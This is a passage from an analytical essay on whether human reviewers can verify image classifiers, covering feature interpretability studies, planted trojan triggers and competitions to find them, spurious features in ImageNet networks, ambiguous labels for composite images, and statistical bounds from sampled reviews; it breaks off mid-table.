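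The plausibility scores have a different problem, since CLIP assigns them and is also one of the models being evaluated. Colin and colleagues repeated the scoring with six other models that compare text with images. Among the five evaluated models of similar size, ViT-B stayed first and SigLIP last each time. The choice of scoring model therefore hardly affected the comparison, but all the scores measured only whether the words fit the crops. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that this does not directly test whether a description captures the feature. Ji and colleagues' test on newly generated images comes closer to doing so.

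Models whose features were active in more concentrated areas of an image tended to have more interpretable features. Models that were better at classifying images or marking out objects did not. Across the six models, the rank correlation between concentration and the pointing score was 0.91. Six is a small sample, and both measures come from the same heatmaps, but the plausibility of descriptions followed concentration just as closely. When a feature is active in one small area, people have something definite to point at. According to Colin and colleagues, features in foundation models tend to be active over wider regions and to mix local content with the surrounding scene. If that is right, people may have the most trouble with features that combine an object and its background. A reviewer checking whether a model associates cows with the grass behind them would most need to understand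 those features.

### Confidence and accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2, yet its features had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement and the second lowest for plausibility. The differences in confidence between models were small, and ViT-B, which had the best pointing score, ranked second in confidence. The result therefore shows that confidence is a poor guide, but not that high confidence is a warning sign. Confidence also correlated only weakly with the two description scores, at 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement.

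Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment received feedback after each trial on whether they had been right. Reviewers of a new network get no such feedback unless a measurement provides it, so they usually have only their own impression of whether they have understood a feature.

A small survey from September 2026 suggests that people can be confident about a feature's behaviour and still be wrong. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues had 16 people describe two features from a sparse autoencoder and then predict how active each would be in further images. Most people named one feature "branches" and the other "water", and a language model working from captions gave similar names. But the correlation between people's predictions and the actual activity averaged only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and it varied widely from person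 to person. The language model reached 0.66 and 0.88. Only 7 of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of the images that did not activate the feature at all, and those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

The survey covered two features and 16 people, which is too few to establish how common this is. But it illustrates how a word like "water" can be correct and still leave open whether the feature responds to a river, a wet road or a blue sky reflected in a window. A reviewer who is satisfied with the word may not realise there is more to find out.

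### Features that are easier to interpret

The best evidence that people could interpret features better comes from showing them distributed features, i.e. directions across many neurons, instead of single neurons, which can respond to unrelated things. Colin and colleagues (2024) compared 80 neurons in ResNet-50 with such directions. For each neuron, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most, used a program to break down the layer's activations on these photographs into ten directions, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

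Different groups, 393 people in all, then chose between two photographs in three versions of the task. The second version made elimination harder by taking the weakly activating images from categories similar to those of the strongly activating images where possible. The third combined photographs with visualizations.

| | Single neurons | Distributed features |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
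| Similar categories on both sides | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs with visualizations | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Distributed features were easier to interpret than single neurons in all three versions, and their advantage was greater in deeper layers. The advantage did not shrink when elimination became harder, so that shortcut is unlikely to explain it. Distributed features also mattered more to the network outside the earliest block of layers, since setting one's activation to zero lowered the class score more than doing the same to a single neuron.

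The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of distributed features, because the researchers did not test the other nine directions for each neuron. Some of what made the neuron confusing may lie in those directions, where it could still affect the network's output. The researchers caution that the task measures how visually coherent a set of images is, which is only a loose proxy for interpretability, and that people can group images correctly without understanding what makes them belong together.

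### From a feature to the whole classifier

These results are moderately encouraging for the first half of the third premise. People without special training can often see what a feature responds to, at least when the feature is highly active, and better methods of finding features make this easier. But to verify a classifier, a reviewer also has to work out the rule that assigns the label from these single features.

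One obstacle is that the features do not account for all of the network's activations. The autoencoder for ViT-B, the model with the best pointing score, reproduces about 72% of the variation in the activations it was trained on, so even perfect descriptions of all 7,680 features would leave out the rest. The features also depend on the random values from which the autoencoder's training starts. When Colin and colleagues (2026) trained a second autoencoder for each model from different random values, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the new set. Leaving out the unmatched features hardly changed the pointing scores, so people could apparently interpret even features that had no close match in the second set.

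Knowing the features also does not reveal how the classifier weighs them. A reviewer might correctly identify hide, horns and grass as features that contribute to "cow" and still not know whether the classifier would label an empty green field "cow".

A feature can also be easy to interpret and wrong for the task. People would probably find it easy to point to a feature that responds to grass, and a cow classifier built on it would score well for interpretability. Colin and colleagues (2026) warn that a model with more interpretable features may still fail when conditions change, and that interpretability scores alone are not evidence of safety. Their participants had to say where a feature was active or what it represented, but not whether it should count towards a label. Researchers have tested that judgement, the second half of the premise, separately by planting faults for people to find.

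## Whether reviewers find wrong concepts that are known to be there

The third premise also requires reviewers to notice when something is wrong. Researchers can measure this only on networks whose faults they know. If a reviewer reports no problem in an ordinary classifier, nobody can tell whether the classifier is sound or the reviewer missed something. Some researchers therefore plant a fault in a network and count how often people find it. The share of faults that people overlook is the miss rate. A complete test also needs networks without the fault, because a reviewer who reports a problem in every network would have a miss rate of zero.

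### Twelve planted faults

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a test of this kind by planting twelve faults, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong label when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the picture. The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only 2.9 points, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the trojans.

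| Kind of trigger | Triggers | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Smiley: "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | Elephant skin: "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in a photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | Fork: "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

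Half of the patches and styles work on any picture, while the others work only on pictures of one class. For example, the green star makes the model label a picture of a wallet "orangutan".

The natural objects are the most realistic of the three kinds. Casper and colleagues point out that any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food, and that this network has learned to associate them with cicadas in much the same way. Its concept of a cicada covers cicadas and many pictures that contain forks.

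The researchers then used nine methods to generate or find images that might reveal the triggers. Four were feature visualizations, either of the unit for the affected class or of units in the layer before it. Two optimised a patch or pattern directly, and two used an image generator to make patches, as in the experiments with bees and flies. The ninth, called SNAFUE, searched about 265,000 natural images for ones that the network represents similarly to the generated patches, and kept those that most raised the score for the wrong label.

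For each method, 100 people saw ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options. The wrong options resembled the right one in colour or meaning. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

### What people could identify

No single method let people identify the trigger more than half the time, and the best one reached 49%. The gain formula from the earlier experiments corrects this for guessing:

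(0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.42.

If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, people knew it about two times in five.

People's success differed greatly between the kinds of fault. None of the nine methods helped them find the four style triggers. If people were only guessing on those, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight to average 49%. This estimate is rough, because people who see useless images may not choose at random. For example, Casper and colleagues (2023) suspect that one method's images, which were essentially noise, happened to look more like the right style than like the other options.

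The methods also failed on different faults, and these failures were hard to predict. People who saw the images from all nine methods together did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Images of inner units were less useful than images of the unit for the affected class. The researchers think this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through many units, each of which also responds to unrelated things.

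Real faults may be harder to find than these, because planted associations tend to be unusually strong and the participants had a list that contained the right answer. Nobody asked them whether the network had a fault at all, so the experiment did not measure the rate of false alarms. But the participants could look at only ten images, whereas someone auditing a real classifier could test a suspicion by running the network on new images.

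A related experiment gave the tools more help by using pictures that already contained a patch trigger. It tested 16 methods that mark the pixels responsible for a label. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which outlines whatever is in the picture without using the network. Only occlusion beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and measures how the network's output changes, so it is itself a small intervention.

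### Four secret faults

The same network had four more faults whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. In one part, teams submitted images or captions to help people identify the original twelve triggers, and an entry by Yun and colleagues beat the record of 49%. In the other part, five teams tried to name the four secret triggers using any method. They knew which labels the faults produced, and the triggers were all everyday objects.

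| Team | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Right | "Barrel" | "White dog" | "Boxing gloves" |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Right | Right | Right | "Christmas tree" |
| Moore and colleagues | Right | "Basket" | Right | Right |
| Nicolson | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Yun and colleagues | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Fifteen of the 20 answers were right, even though there was no list of options to choose from. This is much better than the crowd's 49%, but these answers came from specialists who could experiment with the network, and none of the secret triggers was a style.

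The two teams that named all four triggers also compared the faulty network with one without the fault, an advantage that an ordinary reviewer lacks. Nicolson's method measures how strongly the score for a class responds to each word on a long list, and ranks the words by how much more the faulty network responds than an ordinary ImageNet network does. This works well for "carrot" and "drum", because only the faulty network connects them. It would probably not work for "grass" and "cow", since any other network trained on the same photographs is likely to have learned that connection too.

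Reviewers still could not identify style triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that one competing method, designed mainly to recover patches, worked poorly on other kinds of trigger, especially styles. Casper and colleagues (2024) suggest that current techniques may be unable to express styles in a readable form, or that crowd workers may be unable to interpret them.

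Composite images could have exposed these style faults easily, but only if someone had thought to test the right style. The network labels almost any picture repainted in the elephant-skin style "ice cream", so a reviewer who saw a cat made of elephant skin with that label would immediately know something was wrong. Similarly, a fork produces the label "cicada" in 31% of pictures, so five varied pictures with forks would include at least one such error about 84% of the time (1 − 0.692⁵), but nobody would assemble them without a reason to suspect forks.

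### Programs as reviewers

It is unclear whether programs can replace human reviewers on this task. Casper and colleagues (2023) found that people answered the multiple-choice questions better and more consistently than CLIP. They also had a captioning program describe sets of natural images that fooled an ordinary network, and asked ChatGPT what each set had in common. ChatGPT identified cats and young children as common themes, but it missed the shared colours in a set of black and white objects and found no common theme in images of parallel bars. The researchers judged people clearly better.

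Both comparisons used models that are several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how current models would do. Nicolson's success in 2024 is a better sign of what automation can do, because the method worked from words and scores and did not need anyone to interpret a synthesised image. However, it relied on the fault-free network to do this, and its task was different from the crowd's.

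### Reviewers who do not know what to look for

Competitors and survey participants knew that there was something to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when people don't know this, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used knee X-rays, photographs of ten dog breeds, and hand X-rays that the network had to sort into five age groups. Some of their networks relied on one of three spurious features: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

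To make sure that a network really relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to the associated class:

spurious score = P( f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j ).

Here f(x) is the network's label for image x, and j is the class that goes with the cue. A network counted as faulty if the label changed to j for more than 85% of the images, and as sound if fewer than 10% of the labels changed this way for every cue and class.

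The researchers then tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that influenced a label. Concept scores measure how strongly a class responds to a concept the user has chosen. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced a result. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the cue. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical, and scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity. When applied to the faulty networks on hand X-rays, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag but only between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur.

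The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network did not rely on it. For sound networks, the heatmaps' similarity to the ideal map was between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag therefore gives a reviewer some reason to suspect that the network uses it, but not enough to conclude that it does.

In a separate study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

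| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no kind of explanation led people to reject the faulty network. Heatmaps and concept scores led people to rate it lower than the sound one, but its median rating was still 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, people rejected the faulty network only if they had concept scores. The warning also lowered this group's rating of the sound network from 4 to 3, which suggests that it made people more suspicious in general as well as better informed.

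Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can reveal a visible spurious cue if the user knows about it in advance. Their measurements support this better than their user study does, since users who were warned and given heatmaps or training images still did not reject the faulty network. They also asked users a broad question, whether they would recommend the network. Someone might notice that it uses a tag and still consider it good enough.

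### Spurious features in ordinary networks

These results might suggest that people cannot find a spurious feature unless they know its name, but two large searches of ImageNet classifiers found many that nobody had planted. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the units of such networks tend to respond to things that people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units that contributed most to the class score on average. The contribution of unit j to class i is

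importance = w_ij · r̄_j,

where r̄_j is the unit's average activation on pictures that the network assigns to the class, and w_ij is the weight that connects the unit to the class score.

This produced 1,160 pairs of a unit and a class. For each pair, five crowd workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, to a separate object or to the background. They saw the five pictures that activated the unit most, heatmaps of the active regions, and copies of the pictures altered to strengthen whatever the unit responds to. They also saw a definition of the class and example photographs.

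The majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 pairs, in 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they did so for all five units. The 232 classes included those on which several networks had done best and worst, so the proportion may differ for ImageNet as a whole.

To find out whether such features affect other networks, Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50. Without noise, it recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

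This is good evidence that the network uses the water, but it does not show that water alone would make the network predict "drake". Across all classes, adding noise to spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as adding noise to the objects.

### Photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use a stricter standard in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough for a classifier to predict the label when the object is absent. A classifier that uses a bird feeder as supporting evidence for "hummingbird" might do little damage, but one that labels a feeder "hummingbird" when no hummingbird is there is wrong.

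They also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but looked at directions across many units instead of single units. For each class k, they found the directions along which the training pictures differ most from their average, and rewrote the class score as

f_k(x) = constant + Σ_l α_l(x),

where α_l(x) is the contribution of direction l to the score for picture x. They synthesised an image for each of the 128 directions with the most variation, starting from plain grey, and kept the ten whose images made the network most confident of the class.

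One reviewer then went through all 1,000 classes. For each direction, the reviewer saw the synthesised image, the five training pictures with the highest contribution, and heatmaps. The reviewer marked a direction as spurious only if the synthesised image showed mainly something other than the object, all five pictures contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and yielded 337 suspected features. A second reviewer rejected 15 of them, which left 322 in 233 classes.

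For 100 of these, each from a different class, the researchers collected 75 real photographs that showed the cue without the object. Two people had to agree that the object was absent, and at least two of four networks had to give the wrong label. The dataset, Spurious ImageNet, includes bird feeders labelled "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves labelled "koala".

Because the researchers selected photographs that fooled networks, the dataset shows that the errors happen but not how often. To gauge the frequency, they also gathered ten photographs for each of three classes without using a network to choose them. The ResNet-50 labelled six of the ten feeders "hummingbird", eight of the ten pictures of canals and buildings "gondola", and seven of the ten American flags "flagpole".

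Other networks have learned many of the same cues. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how often a test picture of the object gets a higher probability for its class than a photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignored the cue should score 1, and 0.5 would mean it could not tell the two apart. The average was 0.63 for their ResNet-50, 0.85 for a vision transformer trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and 0.92 for one first trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. A network with a high score can still make many errors. One scored 0.93 for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting without a quill.

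### Why one search missed the bird feeder

The earlier search had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet. This is only a rough miss rate, because the two searches examined different networks, and one network may have learned cues that the other had not. The two searches may also have found different cues in the remaining 54 classes. But at least some of the 46 were real misses, because when Neuhaus and colleagues tested Singla and Feizi's own network, it too relied on bird feeders, graffiti and eucalyptus leaves.

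None of the five units the crowd workers saw for "hummingbird" revealed the feeder, so they had not overlooked it. This is probably because the search ranked units by their average contribution to the class score. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds. Suppose a feeder detector adds 4 to the score when a feeder is present and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is 0.6, so a feather detector that adds 1 in every picture ranks above it. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for variation around the average, which makes a cue in a minority of the pictures easier to find.

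Some errors did come from the reviewers' judgement. Four of the five units for "groom" responded to nearly the same pictures, yet crowd workers classified three as spurious and one as part of the object by majority vote. The vote was 3 to 2 for three of the four units.

Neither group of ImageNet reviewers knew in advance which cue they would find, so reviewers can find a cue without knowing beforehand what it is. It probably helped that they only had to judge whether what they saw was part of a hummingbird, and that the network's activations determined what they saw. By contrast, the people in Adebayo and colleagues' study had to decide whether a whole classifier was good enough, and the people who saw Casper and colleagues' synthesised images often had to interpret something that did not resemble the trigger.

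Objects are also easier for reviewers to find than styles or background blur, because an object such as a bird feeder or a fork has a name, a boundary and a place in the picture that a heatmap can highlight. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may not discover cues that heatmaps and altered pictures cannot show. The 322 features are therefore mostly a sample of the faults that are easiest to see, and nobody knows how many others these networks have.

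### How much an all-clear is worth

The miss rate varied across the evidence. It was about half in the multiple-choice test with the best method, a quarter among the specialists' answers, and close to what guessing would produce for the style triggers. One half is a reasonable assumption for showing how much a review that finds no wrong concepts should change someone's beliefs about a model.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a network relies on a harmful spurious feature for a given class. This is a little higher than the 233 in 1,000 classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues found one, to allow for those they missed. Suppose also that reviewers miss half of such faults (m = 0.5) and raise a false alarm for 10% of sound classes (a = 0.1). If they report nothing, Bayes' rule gives

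P(fault | nothing found) = 0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7(1 − a)) = 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63) ≈ 0.19.

The review has reduced the probability of a fault from 30% to 19%. If the miss rate had been 10%, the probability would have fallen to about 5%.

If a classifier has five classes and faults in them are independent, the probability that none has such a fault rises from 17% before the review to 34% after reviewers clear every class. The makers would have learned something, but at least one class would still more likely than not have a fault.

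On the same assumptions, a reported fault raises the probability that the network has one from 30% to 68%. That is far from certain, but a reported fault, unlike an all-clear, gives the makers something specific to test. For example, they can photograph empty bird feeders and check how the network classifies them, as Neuhaus and colleagues did.

The result also depends on the kind of fault. If reviewers are no more likely to report a problem in a network with a style fault than in a sound one, then m = 1 − a, and the review leaves the probability of such a fault at 30%. A second review helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Ten more crowd workers who saw the same five units for "hummingbird" would probably have missed the feeder too.

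## What the correct label is for an image that fits no class

A bird feeder is not a hummingbird, so a reviewer can tell that a network is wrong if it labels one as the other. Many composites are harder to judge. The fourth premise of the argument for verification is that the composite has a correct label under the intended concept. If it has none, the network's answer is neither right nor wrong.

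### What people see in blended images

The formula that blends two whole pictures also gives the blend its label. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) asked 159 people what they saw in such blends, which were made from low-resolution photographs in ten classes, such as bird, cat and truck.

Seventy of these people looked for the midpoint between two photographs whose classes they knew. They chose, from eleven blends, the one they thought 100 other people would see as an even mixture. On average they chose a blend close to the true midpoint, but individual choices varied. For 101 of the 249 pairs of photographs, the chosen midpoint was 15 points or more from the true one in at least one version of the task. Only 9 pairs had a shift that large in every version, so the task or the people who did it may explain many of the 101 shifts.

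Another 81 people saw one blend at a time, again knowing the classes, and estimated the proportions. Their estimates followed an S-shaped curve, changing slowly near the ends and quickly around the middle. Collins and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each pair of classes, which has the form

h = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(λ − λ₀))),

where λ is the true share of one picture, h is the share people perceive, λ₀ is the share at which the blend looks even, and k sets the steepness. If λ₀ were 0.5 and k were 8, a blend that is 75% cat would look 88% cat. People's average confidence fell from 0.79 for blends with a 10% share of one picture to 0.72 at 25% and 0.63 for even blends.

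For some blends, people's judgments differed much more from the formula. They judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. These are extreme examples, and as few as two people saw each image. Still, if a network labels the first blend "bird", its answer is half right under the formula but right according to the viewers. The proportions used to make an image therefore can't be relied on to supply its correct label. This doesn't threaten the premise, because the blend may well have a correct label, "bird".

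The last eight people did not know which classes the researchers had blended. They named the class they thought others would find most likely, could name a second, and ruled out classes that were definitely absent. On average, 38.3% of the resulting probability went to classes that were not in the blend, so a blend can evidently look like a class that is not in it. Part of the 38.3% may come from the calculation, which gave some probability to every class a person had not ruled out. Also, only two people labelled each image.

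Collins and colleagues also used the 81 people's estimates to train networks. Labels based on the estimated proportions alone worked no better than the formula's labels, but networks trained on labels that also reflected people's confidence gave answers closer to people's on ordinary photographs. A single "correct" label therefore discards useful information about how unsure people are about a blend.

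### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose three reviewers label a composite image "cat" and two label it "elephant". They may disagree because the image is hard to see, or because they see the same thing but differ over what counts as a cat. It may also be that the concept "cat" doesn't determine whether this image counts as one, in which case neither group is mistaken.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make some of these distinctions for people who label data. They separate cases in which the data contain too little information from cases in which the instructions do, and both from carelessness and from differences in values or beliefs. The cause determines the remedy. For example, better instructions will not help anyone see what is in a blurred picture. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), which deals with text, likewise treats vague guidelines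 as a flaw that clearer wording can fix, unlike ambiguity in the text itself. But writing better instructions requires knowing what they should say, and nobody knows that when a concept has no answer.

Three checks could help to find the cause of a disagreement over a composite. The table gives the results one would expect.

| Cause | Clearer image | More detailed instructions | Same reviewer, weeks later |
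|---|---|---|---|
| The image is hard to see | Agreement rises | Little change | Answers often change |
| Reviewers differ over the concept | Little change | Agreement rises | Answers mostly stay the same |
| The concept has no answer | Little change | Agreement rises | Answers may change, or harden into a habit |

Asking people to judge the same item again is the least common of these checks. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported how consistent each person's repeated judgments were. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, people's estimates changed by a median of only 3 points when they saw an image again. But they saw it again in the same session, so they may have remembered their answer.

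Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to analyse such repeats. They model the tendency of person i to label item j correctly on occasion t as

Y*_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j stands for the true label, β_j for the item's difficulty, ρ_i for the person's lasting habits and σ_ijt for passing influences such as fatigue. A second version of the model gives each person their own truth, μ_j + δ_ij. If people differ from each other but repeat their own answers, δ or ρ is the likely reason. If everyone wavers on the same item, the item is.

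Chew and colleagues applied the model to *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset in which four people judged how pairs of sentences relate and reviewed the labels two months later. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the variance was 0.55 between items and 0.09 between people. When it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, the variances were 0.00 and 1.41. The same labels can therefore be evidence of difficult items or of inconsistent people, depending on what counts as the truth. Four people are too few for a firm estimate, and the items were sentence pairs rather than images, but reviewers of composites would also have to choose what counts as the truth.

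Agreement between people is easier to measure but less conclusive. Low agreement is compatible with every row of the table. Harvey and colleagues point out that people can share the same misreading of a concept, so even high agreement doesn't establish that a label is correct.

None of these checks reliably shows whether reviewers understand a concept differently or the concept gives the image no correct label. Detailed instructions produce agreement in both cases, because they record either what the makers already meant or, when there was no correct label, a new decision. One way to find out is to ask several of the makers separately, before anyone runs the network, what the label should be and why. There probably was a correct label if they give the same one for reasons that follow from the classifier's purpose, and there probably wasn't if each of them has to invent a rule.

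### Concepts with gaps

In *Verifiability* (1945), the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our concepts leave some cases undecided, which he called open texture. In *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

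Waismann imagines a cat in the next room that someone sees, strokes and hears purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. More observation would not settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody has ever had to decide how the word "cat" applies to such a creature.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which affects words like "heap" and "pink". He wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." People can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres, but they cannot write rules for cases they have not foreseen. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, adds that Waismann exempted the concepts of logic and mathematics from open texture.

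Shapiro and Roberts observe that gaps in a concept often appear when something people took for granted stops being true. The word "mother" caused little trouble while the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology separated these roles, there was no point in asking which woman was the real mother. Composite images are designed to separate cues, so they can reveal a concept's gaps in the same way.

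### The cat in elephant skin

The cat-shaped figure with elephant skin seems to be one of Waismann's cases. One objection is that "cat" names a natural kind, a category that science discovers rather than one that people draw up. On this view, an animal with the ancestry and biology of a cat is a cat whatever its skin looks like, just as anything with the right atomic number is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the underlying theory, but note that natural-kind words apply only in worlds sufficiently like ours. The objection does not help to label the composite, because the image shows no real animal whose biology anyone could examine.

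A better reason to think the figure has a correct label is that the classifier's task is to say what a picture shows, and people already say that pictures of bronze, knitted and charcoal cats show cats. They can say the same of a cat with an unusual surface. If the makers meant "cat" in this sense, then "cat" is correct and ResNet-50's answer, "Indian elephant", is wrong.

But a close-up of an elephant's flank is also a picture of an elephant, so the skin gives the label "elephant" some support. The same problem is clearer in a cat-shaped figure filled with small bottles. The picture shows both bottles and the shape of a cat, so either label is defensible, and the difficulty comes from having to choose only one.

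An animal with a cow's head and a camel's hump is a more convincing gap than a cow with an odd surface, because the ordinary use of "cow" and "camel" doesn't determine whether the head or the hump decides the label. Shapiro and Roberts write that speakers in such cases make a decision, use the old word in two senses, or coin a new one. A classifier's makers can likewise write a rule or add a label for hybrids, but they need to do so before training. If they write the rule after seeing the network's answer, they cannot say that the network failed to learn it, because the rule was not part of the intended concept.

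They could also leave hybrids out of the stated range, as researchers leave out white noise. The premise would then be true of every remaining image, but the verified claim would no longer cover images in which the head and the hump conflict.

### Judging cues instead of labels

A defender of human review can reply that reviewers only need to say which cues ought to matter, not label the whole image. They can know that the grass under the hybrid is irrelevant without deciding what the hybrid is.

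This reply is strongest when reviewers compare two images. Let x be the hybrid on grass and x′ the same hybrid on sand. Suppose the network answers "cow" for x and "camel" for x′. Someone might settle the hybrid's label in favour of the head, the hump or a new class, but on any of these decisions both images would get the same label. The network's two answers therefore cannot both be right, even though neither image has a correct label yet. In general, if a cue c is no part of the intended concept, then

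f(x) = f(x′)

should hold for every pair of images that differ only in c, where f is the network's rule.

This restores much of the ability to refute that was lost without a correct label. But the pair must differ in nothing else that affects the network, so a trace left by the pasting could mislead the reviewers. Reviewers who judge a single image need to know even more. If they say that the network should rely on the head, they must also know what it did rely on, which is the second premise again.

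The reply is much less useful for verification. If the network gives the same answer for a hybrid on grass and on sand, that shows only that this change of ground didn't affect its answer for this hybrid. Verification would require reviewers to judge every cue the network uses, including those they haven't thought of, and say how much each should count.

When a cue is part of a concept, it is often unclear how much the cue should count. Stripes are evidence for "zebra" over "horse", so a network that changes its answer from "horse" to "zebra" when someone adds stripes has not made an obvious mistake. But the concept "zebra" doesn't determine how many stripes outweigh the build of a horse. The figure in elephant skin raises the same question, since shape and skin are both real evidence about animals. Reviewers may agree that both matter and still have no basis for choosing which should decide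 the label.

Other concepts depend on their surroundings. A groom is a man at his own wedding, and a viewer may be able to recognize him only by the bride, the clothes and the ceremony. Singla and Feizi's crowd workers may have disagreed over "groom" because there is no clear line between a groom and his setting. Similarly, a plain strip of plastic is a space bar only as part of a keyboard. For such classes, a rule that the background must not matter would be wrong.

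Which cues matter can also depend on the purpose of the labels. Shapiro and Roberts note that a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. A reviewer who doesn't know whether a classifier is meant for recipes or botany can't say whether it relies on the right properties of a tomato. The classifier's makers can remove this uncertainty by stating its purpose, but they have less control over judgments that vary with the reviewer's own assumptions. Harvey and colleagues give the example of identifying a person's skin tone from a photograph, which is subjective even though it sounds objective.

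People may know the correct label for an image without knowing all the cues that support it. For example, a reviewer may know that a patient has pneumonia without being able to name every sign of it in the X-ray. The reviewer can reject a detector that relies on a hospital's text tag. But if the detector relies on a faint pattern that no doctor has described, the reviewer cannot tell by looking whether the pattern is a sign of the disease or an accident of the data. Follow-up tests on the patients could show how often the label is right, but it would take medical research to determine whether the pattern is a sign of the disease.

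## What agreement on the reviewed images shows about the rest

Suppose every reviewed image has a correct label and the network gives that label. The fifth premise of the argument for verification is that this agreement extends to the images nobody reviewed. Whether it does depends on how the reviewed images were chosen and what we can assume about the network.

### Images drawn at random

Random drawing needs the fewest assumptions. If a network mislabels a share p of the images from some source, and reviewers draw n of them at random, the probability that they see no mistake is

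(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a network mislabels a fraction p of the images from a source, the probability that n randomly drawn images contain no mistake is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 such images, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the network mislabels less than about 1% of the images from that source. They don't need to know which cues the network uses to make this estimate.

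The bound is weak for rare faults. A fault that affects one image in 10,000 has a 97% chance of not appearing in 300 draws, yet it would cause about 100 errors a day in a system that labels a million pictures a day. Ruling out a fault this rare with the same confidence would take about 30,000 images without a mistake. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every wrong label. If they miss half, 300 images support a bound of only 2%.

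A bigger limitation is that the bound covers only images drawn in the same way, so it can't rule out a background rule if every cow in the source stands on grass and every camel on sand. The makers could widen the source by having a program combine animals and backgrounds at random. The bound would then cover the program's images, in the proportions it produces them. Composites that a reviewer picks by hand aren't a random sample, so three hundred correct answers on them don't limit the error rate on composites the reviewer didn't think of.

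### Two combinations out of eight

Hand-picked composites can still be useful if they distinguish between the rules a network might have learned. Suppose pictures differ only in the animal (cow or camel), the ground (grass or sand) and the sky (cloudy or clear). In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass under a cloudy sky and every camel stands on sand under a clear one. The training pictures therefore include only two of the eight possible combinations. A rule that fits those two can give either label to each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the training pictures.

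The table shows how three of these rules label the six composites.

| Composite | Follow the animal | Follow the ground | Follow the majority of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
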